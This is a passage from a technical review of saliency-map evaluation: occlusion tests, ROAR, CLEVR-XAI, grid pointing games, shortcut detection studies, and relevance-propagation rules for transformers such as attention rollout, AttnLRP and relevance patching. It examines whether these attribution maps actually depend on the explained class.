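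A class-insensitive map can score better on an occlusion test than a map that depends on the class. Suppose a photograph of a dog has four regions: head, body, grass and sky. Covering the head lowers the dog logit by 5, covering the body lowers it by 3, and covering the grass or sky has no effect. A map that marks whatever excites the early layers ranks the head and body first, so covering its top two regions lowers the logit by 8, the largest possible drop. A map that depends on the class but is noisy might rank the head first and the grass second, in which case covering its top two regions lowers the logit by only 5.

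Now suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat, and covering either animal lowers its own logit by 8 and raises the other's by 1. The class-insensitive map always highlights the same animal, say the dog. Covering the dog lowers the explained class's logit by 8 when we explain "dog" and raises it by 1 when we explain "cat", an average fall of 3.5. A noisy map that highlights the right animal three times out of four gives an average fall of 5.75.

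Most ImageNet photographs resemble the first case, so Binder and colleagues' result is good evidence that guided backpropagation and LRP find pixels the network responds to. It does little to show whether the maps depend on the class.

Blurring also favours maps that follow edges and texture, because it barely changes a patch of clear sky but changes a patch of fur much more. Even a plain edge filter would give the sky low values, so it would have been a useful control.

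### Removing pixels and training again

A network's output may fall because a covered image looks strange to it, even if no useful information is gone. To separate the two causes, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, trained new networks on the altered images. They call the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
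2. In each image, replace the highest-scored 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their average accuracy on the altered test images.

The steeper the fall in accuracy, the better the map.

They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made this order look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 uninformative inputs (75%) were gone and the first informative one was removed.

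Retraining makes a large difference on photographs too. Replacing 90% of the pixels at random cut the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%.

Guided backpropagation, the gradient and integrated gradients all did worse than a random ranking, and none beat an edge filter. They did worse than random at every level of pixel removal and on all three datasets (ImageNet, a set of bird photographs and a set of food photographs). With 90% of the pixels removed, the best and worst of the three methods were only about four or five percentage points apart on each dataset. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP.

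Guided backpropagation therefore does poorly on ROAR, but the gradient does just as poorly, even though it depends on the class and the later layers. So ROAR can't be measuring that dependence.

We might expect a useless ranking to do about as well as a random one, so a result below random needs an explanation. One likely cause is the sign of the scores. If the test removes pixels from the highest score downwards, the last pixels left have the most negative scores. In a gradient map, a strongly negative score marks a highly influential pixel, just as a strongly positive one does, so the test would keep some of the most influential pixels until last. This fits another result from the same paper, that squaring the scores before ranking lifted all three methods slightly above random.

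Hooker and colleagues got much better results by computing maps for 15 noisy copies of each image and taking either the average of the squared scores or the variance of the scores. On the bird photographs, guided backpropagation produced the best of these combined maps. Its scores therefore do contain information about which pixels matter, although this was not apparent from the plain ranking.

The retrained network can also use the positions of the removed pixels as cues, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a map follows outlines, removing its top pixels draws the object's outline in a flat colour. A map that depends on the class can reveal even more. Suppose a method always marked the left half of the image for "cat" and the right half for "dog", and the experimenter explained the correct class each time. The retrained network could then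 identify the class from the position of the gap and keep its full accuracy. ROAR would give the method a bad score because its maps depend on the class.

The smoothness of a map also affects its test results. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a ROAR test on CIFAR-10. For guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth and coarse, was among the best methods. The paper's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM, but smoothing its maps brought it to a similar level.

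### Questions about coloured shapes

If we know in advance which pixels a decision depends on, we can judge a map without altering the image or the network. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) builds such a test from computer-generated scenes. Each scene shows three to ten shapes on a grey surface, and the network answers a question about them, such as what colour a particular object is.

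The known answer is a mask of the pixels in the object the question is about. The test includes 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones, which may involve several. Arras and colleagues prefer such scenes to ordinary photographs because the object in a photograph is often large and central, so even a map that always highlights the centre does well.

They use two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of a map's total relevance that falls inside the mask. Rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scored pixels that fall inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. The table gives the averages for simple questions that the network answered correctly.

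| Method | Mass accuracy, target object | Rank accuracy, target object | Mass accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| DeconvNet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

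LRP also ranked first on the complex questions when the mask contained only the objects most specific to the question. Arras and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the randomisation tests, ROAR and the work of Sixt and colleagues.

The scores partly depend on how each method was set up, because many variants were tried and the one that scored best on the target masks was kept. Integrated gradients, for example, scored 0.27 with a black reference image but 0.71 with the average colour. A grey reference gives grey background pixels scores near zero whatever the network has learned, just as a black reference does for black pixels.

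The best LRP variant used the z+ rule in every hidden layer and a special rule for the pixels. A composite variant with a near-equivalent of LRP-0 in the last three layers scored the same or slightly lower. When Arras and colleagues used that near-equivalent in all the dense layers, the score was consistently lower. So the class sensitivity that composite rules restore does not raise the score on this benchmark.

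We can estimate how much of the relevance on objects falls on the target by dividing the first column by the last. The result is about 89% for LRP, 81% for guided backpropagation and 74% for the gradient. So the two methods that depend least on the class put the largest shares of this relevance on the target when there are several objects.

Sixt and Landgraf's re-run of this test explains how this is possible. The z+ maps followed the question but hardly responded to the answer. The masks can't reveal that a map ignores the answer, because the mask depends only on the question and is the same for every answer. If the question is about an object's shape, the evidence for both "cube" and "sphere" is on the same object. A correct map for "sphere" should therefore stay on that object but score its details differently. A sharp corner, for instance, is evidence for "cube" and against "sphere".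 The z+ rule can't show this difference because all its scores have the same sign.

Sixt and Landgraf therefore point out that if someone retrained the network's final layers for a new task, or altered them so that the network answered "sphere" instead of "cube", the z+ map would not show the change. The map would still score well on the masks.

Arras and colleagues also defend maps that look alike for different classes in ordinary image classification. A classifier detects all the important features in an image, whichever class we ask about, and only the last layer combines them into class scores. They therefore find the similarity unsurprising and think researchers may overstate the need for maps to differ.

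This fairly describes how the features arise, but an explanation of the dog logit must also include the last layer. If that layer gives the cat's features no weight in the dog logit, a map for "dog" shouldn't mark the cat. A test with several photographs in one image indicates that an explanation method can use this information.

### Grids of several photographs

The grid pointing game, which Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used on VGG-11 and ResNet-18, joins four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid. The network must have classified each photograph with at least 99% confidence on its own. For each class, the score is the share of positive relevance that falls on the matching photograph:

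Lᵢ = (positive relevance in cell i) / (positive relevance in the whole grid)

A map that spreads relevance evenly scores 1/4. A map that stays the same for all four classes also averages 1/4, because its four shares add up to 1. An average clearly above 1/4 therefore proves that the map depends on the class. Neither an ordinary occlusion score nor a CLEVR-XAI score can prove this.

At the pixel level, guided backpropagation, the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients all did poorly. The gradient methods put positive relevance outside the right photograph almost as often as inside it. So a score near 1/4 could mean either that a map ignores the class or that it is merely noisy.

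Rao and colleagues then explained only the last part of the network, starting from the final convolutional layer. Gradient × input and integrated gradients now located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. The features at that layer are the same for all four classes, but the gradient selects those that matter for one class. Shared features therefore don't force the maps to look alike, which answers the defence by Arras and colleagues.

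They also smoothed the pixel maps with a broad blur. On VGG-11, integrated gradients with a blur 257 pixels wide did better than Grad-CAM on the final layer, despite explaining the whole network. Smoothing can't add information about the class, so the noisy map must already have contained it. A map that is the same for every class remains so after blurring and still averages 1/4. Smoothing can therefore help separate noise from class-insensitivity, and it would be useful to try it on guided backpropagation.

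A failure to improve with smoothing isn't conclusive, though. On ResNet-18, smoothing helped integrated gradients but not gradient × input. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which recentres the values between layers and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. When they added batch normalisation to VGG-11, smoothing no longer helped gradient × input on that network.

In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, the same group added LRP and moved to deeper networks. Their main version of LRP used a rule close to LRP-0 in the dense layers and the z+ rule in most of the convolutional ones. It scored well from the final layer down to the pixels. They suspect this is because the z+ rule favours positive contributions and the score counts only positive relevance. But that can't be the whole reason, because a map that ignored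 the class would still average only 1/4. The information about the class must enter in the layers above those that use the z+ rule.

The good result is compatible with local convergence. Each photograph takes up a quarter of the grid, so the class only has to brighten or dim large areas, and the test doesn't assess detail within a photograph. The grid is 448 pixels wide, twice the usual size, so relevance has to spread farther in the last convolutional layers before it evens out across the whole picture. This may be why LRP did well even on ResNet-152, although Sixt and colleagues found that composite rules did not prevent global convergence on ResNet-50 at the usual size.

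The pointing game assumes that the other photographs in the grid don't contribute to the explained class's score, which can be false. In one grid with two breeds of dog, covering the second dog changed the score for the first, probably because the breeds share features. A map that marked both dogs would then be partly right.

Rao and colleagues designed DiFull to remove this doubt. In DiFull, each photograph has its own classification head and no connection to the other heads, so any relevance on another photograph is certainly wrong. All the backpropagation methods they tested in 2022, including guided backpropagation, got nearly perfect scores, because no signal can travel along a missing connection. Grad-CAM did worse. DiFull placed photographs of the same class in two opposite corners, and Grad-CAM marked both although only one could affect the output.

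But DiFull can't detect class-insensitivity, because choosing a class also means choosing a head, and the head determines which photograph the backward signal can reach. A method that copied the photograph below the chosen head would get a perfect score. DiFull is therefore easier for class-insensitive methods to pass, even though it is the stricter test of faithfulness.

### Shortcuts, brain scans and users

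People often use saliency maps to look for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the object. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to find that a classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. They confirmed this by adding the tag to a picture of a car, which the classifier then labelled as a horse.

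This is a success for LRP, but it doesn't show whether LRP maps from deep networks depend on the class. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique without a long chain of neural network layers, so the rank-1 argument barely applies. Even a class-insensitive map could also show the tag to a user who looks in the corner, because early layers respond to the tag's sharp edges.

Such a map can give false alarms. If two networks had the same early layers, but the last layer of one used the tag and the last layer of the other gave it no weight, a class-insensitive method would mark the tag in both. The map can suggest that a network uses a shortcut, but only an experiment like the one with the car can confirm it.

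In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues found that the explanation methods they tested could reveal a model's reliance on a misleading background. But modified backpropagation methods couldn't help users tell a trained network from one with random upper layers. In a user study, participants failed to identify defective models from the explanation maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

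Their later paper, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), deals with the harder case in which the user doesn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective in this case, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps also sometimes indicated a shortcut that the model did not use, the false alarm described above.

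In a user study by Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020), LRP maps helped participants learn some of the features a network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output for new images. We would expect this if the maps showed what the early layers detect but little about how the later layers use it, although people may also struggle to generalise from correct maps.

Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) applied LRP to a network that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI scans. The maps differed greatly between patients, and much of the relevance fell on the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus, where the disease is known to cause damage. Healthy people's scans received very little relevance for the disease.

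All three findings could occur even if the map did not depend on the later layers. Different brains produce different images, so their maps should differ. Shrunken tissue changes the local structure of the scan, and early layers may respond to that directly. The low relevance in healthy people follows from conservation, because the network's output for the disease is low for a healthy brain.

The maps could still be right, because if the evidence is local, a map of what the early layers detect may well show the right places. But a doctor who asks why the network diagnosed this patient needs to know whether the marked tissue counted for or against the disease. A simple check would be to make a map for "healthy" from the same scan. If the normalised maps for "healthy" and "Alzheimer's" looked the same, the doctor couldn't read either as evidence for its diagnosis.

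### Which designs can reveal class-insensitivity

To reveal class-insensitivity, a test has to keep the input and the network fixed, change the class, and have a correct answer that changes with it. An occlusion test can meet these conditions if it uses images with two objects. Let S_A and S_B be the maps for classes A and B, and measure

D = (fall in A's logit after covering the top regions of S_A) − (fall in A's logit after covering the top regions of S_B)

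If the two maps are the same, D is exactly zero, however well they mark the objects. In the earlier dog-and-cat example, a correct map gives 8 − (−1) = 9.

| Design | What changes between the maps | How a class-insensitive map can score |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with one object per image | The image | As well as a perfect map |
| ROAR | The image | Above or below random, depending on the ranking and smoothness |
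| CLEVR-XAI | The image and the question | As well as a perfect map |
| DiFull | The photograph connected to the class | As well as a perfect map |
| Grid pointing game | The class | 1/4 on average |
| Occlusion with two maps per image | The class | Zero |

Pure noise would also average 1/4 in the pointing game and zero in the last test. The random-logit test can distinguish the two, because noisy maps differ from class to class.

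## Relevance rules in transformers

The proofs and most of the experiments so far deal with convolutional and dense networks. Current language models and many newer image classifiers are transformers, which need their own backward rules. One popular method, attention rollout, multiplies non-negative matrices, as the z+ rule does. The newer LRP rules for transformers keep negative contributions.

A transformer treats its input as a list of tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token by a vector. For each token, an attention layer computes a weighted average of the tokens' "value" vectors. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, because they come from a softmax over scores that compare pairs of tokens. A feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector separately. Normalisation layers rescale each vector to a standard size, and residual connections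 (the skip connections of ResNet) add each block's input to its output. Many transformer classifiers compute their output from the vector of one extra token, the class token.

### Attention rollout and the residual connection

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to estimate how much of each input token reaches a given token in a higher layer. They average a layer's attention weights into one matrix W, mix it half and half with the identity matrix I to account for the residual connection, and multiply the results from all L layers:

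A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I, rollout = A_L … A₂ A₁

Row i of the product lists each input token's share of output token i. Every row sums to 1, so the convergence argument applies to rows instead of columns.

Suppose there are two tokens and every attention matrix is [[0.7, 0.3], [0.4, 0.6]], which is the earlier two-neuron matrix with rows and columns swapped. Without the identity, each layer shrinks the difference between the rows to 0.3 of its size. Averaging the attention matrix with the identity, which acts like the skip connection in the earlier example, raises this factor to 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.65. After 12 layers, about 0.006 of the difference remains with the identity (0.65¹²), compared with about 5 × 10⁻⁷ without it (0.3¹²).

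Both rows approach (4/7, 3/7), so rollout's scores end up the same for every output token. Within each row, the first input token still gets a larger share than the second.

In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) measured this in transformers that predict a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. They trained networks of 3 to 20 layers with three random seeds each. Their measure, the Dobrushin coefficient, is one minus the smallest overlap between any two rows, so it is zero when all rows are equal.

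| Layers | Measured coefficient | Coefficient if each layer halved it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

The last column shows the values we would see if attention erased every difference and only the identity preserved any. The measured values are close to these, so the identity accounts for most of the difference that remains in these networks. However, they were measured on rollout matrices averaged over the test set, and the average coefficient for single inputs may be larger, though it can't be smaller. Biccari and colleagues also point out that convergence isn't guaranteed in general, because the shrinkage could weaken from layer to layer.

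The networks still distinguished between measurements, explaining about 69% of the variance in age at every depth, while the coefficient fell by five orders of magnitude. Rollout leaves out the value vectors, feed-forward blocks and normalisation, so it can converge even if the network keeps its tokens distinct.

### Why rollout cannot depend on the class

The rollout formula doesn't include the class, so the map is exactly the same for every class, even in a network with one layer. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates each token's contribution to the class token regardless of which logit is highest. The formula also omits the final classification layer, so replacing that layer's weights with random ones would not change the map.

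The formula includes the attention in the later layers, but convergence limits its effect. In the 12-layer example, replacing the attention in the top two layers can shift at most 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%, of a row's total from one token to the other. Replacing it in the top six layers can shift at most 7.5%.

Biccari and colleagues compared trained networks with completely random ones rather than randomising layer by layer. The two average profiles differed by only 7 to 8% of the total, because both were fairly close to uniform. But the order of the measurements changed, so the outcome of a randomisation test would depend on whether it compared ranks or sizes.

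Rollout can nevertheless do well on tests that don't change the class. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the missing verb of a sentence is singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.71 with rollout and 0.29 with the last layer's raw attention weights. But with only two classes, replacing a word changes both probabilities by the same amount in opposite directions, so a score that ignores the class can match the size of the change. On a sentiment classifier, they found a correlation of only 0.13 between rollout and input gradients.

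Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours the first tokens in decoders, the type of transformer behind most language models. In a decoder, each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token attends only to itself and its row stays (1, 0, 0, …) at any depth. If all rows converge, they must converge to this one. For example, if the second token divides its attention equally between the first token and itself, its row after mixing with the identity is (0.25, 0.75, 0, …). After 12 such layers, only 0.75¹², or about 3%, of its row remains on the second token.

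*AtMan* (2023) describes a way to use rollout to explain a particular target in a decoder, by appending the target to the prompt and collecting the attention from those last positions. The target then affects the map by changing the input, much as a new question did for the z+ maps in the test with coloured shapes, and the method still ignores the network's output distribution. Rollout reached an average precision of 43.6 on OpenImages, against 65.5 for the paper's own method. Rollout's maps had large artefacts at the last two image patches, not the first ones, so convergence to the first token can't be the only problem.

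### Bringing in the class through gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) made rollout class-specific in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. According to Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, they weighted the attention by a combination of gradients and LRP-like relevance. In a later paper from the same year, *Generic Attention-Model Explainability*, they dropped the relevance part because this improved the results. The simpler version replaces each attention matrix by

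mean over heads of [∇W ⊙ W]⁺

where ∇W is the gradient of the explained logit with respect to the attention weights. It then adds the identity and multiplies the layers as before.

In a small example, a class token attends equally to two image patches. One shows a cat and has the value vector (1, 0), and the other shows a dog and has (0, 1). The attention layer outputs their average, (0.5, 0.5). The cat logit is twice the first entry minus the second, and the dog logit is twice the second minus the first. Ignoring the identity matrix, rollout gives the patches scores of (0.5, 0.5) for either class. The gradient of the cat logit with respect to the two attention weights is (2, −1). Multiplying it by the weights gives (1, −0.5), and keeping only the positive part gives (1, 0). The same steps for the dog logit give (0, 1).

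The method still multiplies non-negative matrices, so the product may approach rank 1. But the class changes the matrices in every layer, whereas in the z+ rule it only selects the vector at the top. So even if all rows became alike, the common row for "cat" could differ from the one for "dog". Because of clipping, the map can't show that the dog patch counts against "cat".

### Three rules that keep the signs

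Ordinary gradient × input produces scores that cancel out in a common type of normalisation layer, which divides every entry of a vector by the vector's root mean square. For the vector (3, 4), the divisor is 3.54, so the first output is 0.85. Gradient × input gives the two inputs scores of 0.54 and −0.54 for this output. The scores always add up to zero because doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged (apart from the effect of a tiny stabilising constant). If we treat the divisor as a constant when taking the gradient, the scores are 0.85 and 0, which add up to the output.

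Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) used this fix in *XAI for Transformers*, which introduced conservative propagation. They also held the attention weights constant, so relevance travels only through the value vectors. In the cat and dog example, the patches get (1, −0.5) for "cat" and (−0.5, 1) for "dog", and each pair adds up to its logit of 0.5. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations applied LRP rules only in the attention blocks, not in the feed-forward blocks.

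Achtibat and colleagues object that constant attention weights hide why a token attended where it did. Their method, AttnLRP, sends half of the relevance to the value vectors and half to the attention weights, from where it passes through the softmax to the scores behind them. If s is the softmax output and R its relevance, score xᵢ receives

xᵢ (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) adapted LRP into relevance patching, a method for searching for the components inside a language model that produce a certain behaviour.

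| Method | Attention | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient |
| Conservative propagation | Weights constant | Divisor constant |
| AttnLRP | Half to the weights, half to the values | Divisor constant |
| Relevance patching, as tested | Ordinary gradient | Divisor constant |

All three LRP methods stay close to gradient × input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes its version of attention LRP as the input multiplied by a gradient with modified local rules, which takes a single backward pass. AttnLRP's softmax rule is exactly gradient × input. If Rⱼ = sⱼgⱼ, where gⱼ is the gradient at output j, the bracket becomes the gradient at xᵢ. The halving is needed because gradient × input credits each factor of a product with the whole product. Without it, each factor in 3 · 2 would get 6, for a total of 12.

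Some of these choices are arbitrary. AttnLRP's general rule gives each of N factors an equal share of the relevance, so three factors multiplied in one step get a third each. If the software multiplies two of them first and then the third, the shares are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, although the network computes the same function. Adding a constant to all the scores before a softmax leaves the attention weights unchanged but can change the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues derive their rules from deep Taylor decomposition, with the input itself as the reference point for the softmax and zero for the normalisation. Since that theory puts so few limits on the choice of reference point, the derivation adds little support for the rules.

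### Why the non-negative proof does not apply

The vectors in a transformer contain negative numbers, and so do its weight matrices. The backward matrices of the three LRP methods therefore have entries of both signs, and the shrinking-cone argument fails. This is true even of conservative propagation, which does use non-negative attention weights to move relevance between tokens. Suppose these weights were the same for every output token, with aⱼ for input token j. For a single attention head, the token's relevance would be

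aⱼ (vⱼ · g)

where vⱼ is its value vector and g is the backward signal, added up over the output tokens and carried back to the values. The class enters through g, and a different g can raise one token's score and lower another's. The cat and dog patches, with equal attention weights, show exactly this.

These rules may still be unsafe, even though there is no proof that they converge. LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 also allows negative relevance, yet it converged in convolutional networks. The rules' similarity to gradient × input is a better reason for optimism, because LRP-0 is also similar to gradient × input and did not converge in those networks.

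That reason is weaker for image transformers. Achtibat and colleagues found AttnLRP noisy on images, so they used the gamma rule in those networks' linear layers, which moves the method closer to the z+ rule.

### Faithfulness on images and text

To test faithfulness, Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens in order of relevance, once starting from the most relevant and once from the least relevant, and recorded the model's confidence in its output. The score is the area between the two confidence curves, and a higher score means a more faithful explanation. They used ViT-B-16, an image transformer, and LLaMA 2-7B, a language model.

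| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Conservative propagation | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| The same with the gamma rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
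| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Rollout beats random on images even though it ignores the class, which makes sense if most pictures show one main object. It does worse than random on LLaMA, a decoder. Weighting the attention by gradients raises the next-word score from −3.49 to 9.79. This is good evidence that the signal from the output helps, although the clipping also changes the map.

On images, the gamma rule accounts for nearly all of AttnLRP's lead over conservative propagation. Adding that rule to conservative propagation raises its score from 2.53 to 6.06, and the new treatment of attention adds only another 0.13. On text, where neither method uses the gamma rule, AttnLRP has a clear lead. AttnLRP also does much better on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that routes tokens between several feed-forward blocks. When Mixtral answers questions about a text, AttnLRP's highest-scored token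 is part of the correct answer in 96% of cases, compared with 50% for conservative propagation.

None of these tests keeps the input fixed and changes which output is explained, so a map that did not depend on the class could in principle score well.

Biccari and colleagues compared rollout with expected gradients, a relative of integrated gradients, in their age-prediction networks. On average, the two methods shared between 50% and 78% of their six highest-ranked measurements, depending on depth, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Over all 72 measurements, the rank correlation was close to zero. The agreement on the highest-ranked measurements is encouraging, but the comparison can't test class sensitivity either, because these networks have only one output.

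### Relevance patching and real interventions

In activation patching, the experimenter measures what a component of a language model does by running the model on one prompt, overwriting the component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and recording how the output changes. This takes a separate run for each component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each activation difference by the gradient. Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP.

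Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hold the normalisation divisor constant, as well as the factor by which each activation function multiplies its input. In the Qwen2 and Gemma2 models, they also halve the signal at gates, where two activations are multiplied. They list the constant-attention rule as an option but do not use it in their experiments.

They tested the method on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to name the person who receives something, as in "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to". The second prompt of each pair swaps the two people. The output is the difference between the logits of the two names. The table shows how well each estimate correlates with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching. The residual stream is the running sum that the residual connections carry from layer to layer.

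| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

Relevance patching had a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of 24 comparisons across eight models. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. Attribution patching is a good control because the two methods differ only in the backward signal. The correlations are much lower for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so the results for small models may not carry over to large ones.

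This experiment comes closer to testing class sensitivity than the faithfulness scores do. The backward pass is linear in its starting signal, so the scores for a difference between two logits are the scores for one name minus the scores for the other. If the rule gave both names identical scores, the difference would be zero everywhere and could not correlate with the interventions. But correlation ignores scale, so a small difference could still match the interventions well, as with contrastive LRP, even if the maps for the two names looked almost the same.

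Achtibat and colleagues also intervened on the model Phi-1.5, which completed "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". They used AttnLRP to find a neuron that responds to text about cold and, with another prompt, one that responds to text about sweets. When they switched off the cold neuron and strongly amplified the sweets neuron, the model wrote about a candy store instead. This shows that the neurons can influence the output, but the two explanations used different prompts and started from different words.

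The main experiments on AttnLRP and relevance patching did not include a class swap on a fixed input, a layer-by-layer randomisation test or a measurement of CSC, so they leave open whether signed rules converge in deep transformers. All three tests would be easy to run. For the prompt about ice bears, one could explain "desert" instead of "Arctic" and compare the token scores. For CSC, one would compare the two random signals token by token. The most useful comparison would be between image transformers with and without the gamma rule, because that rule improves the faithfulness score the most and makes convergence more likely.
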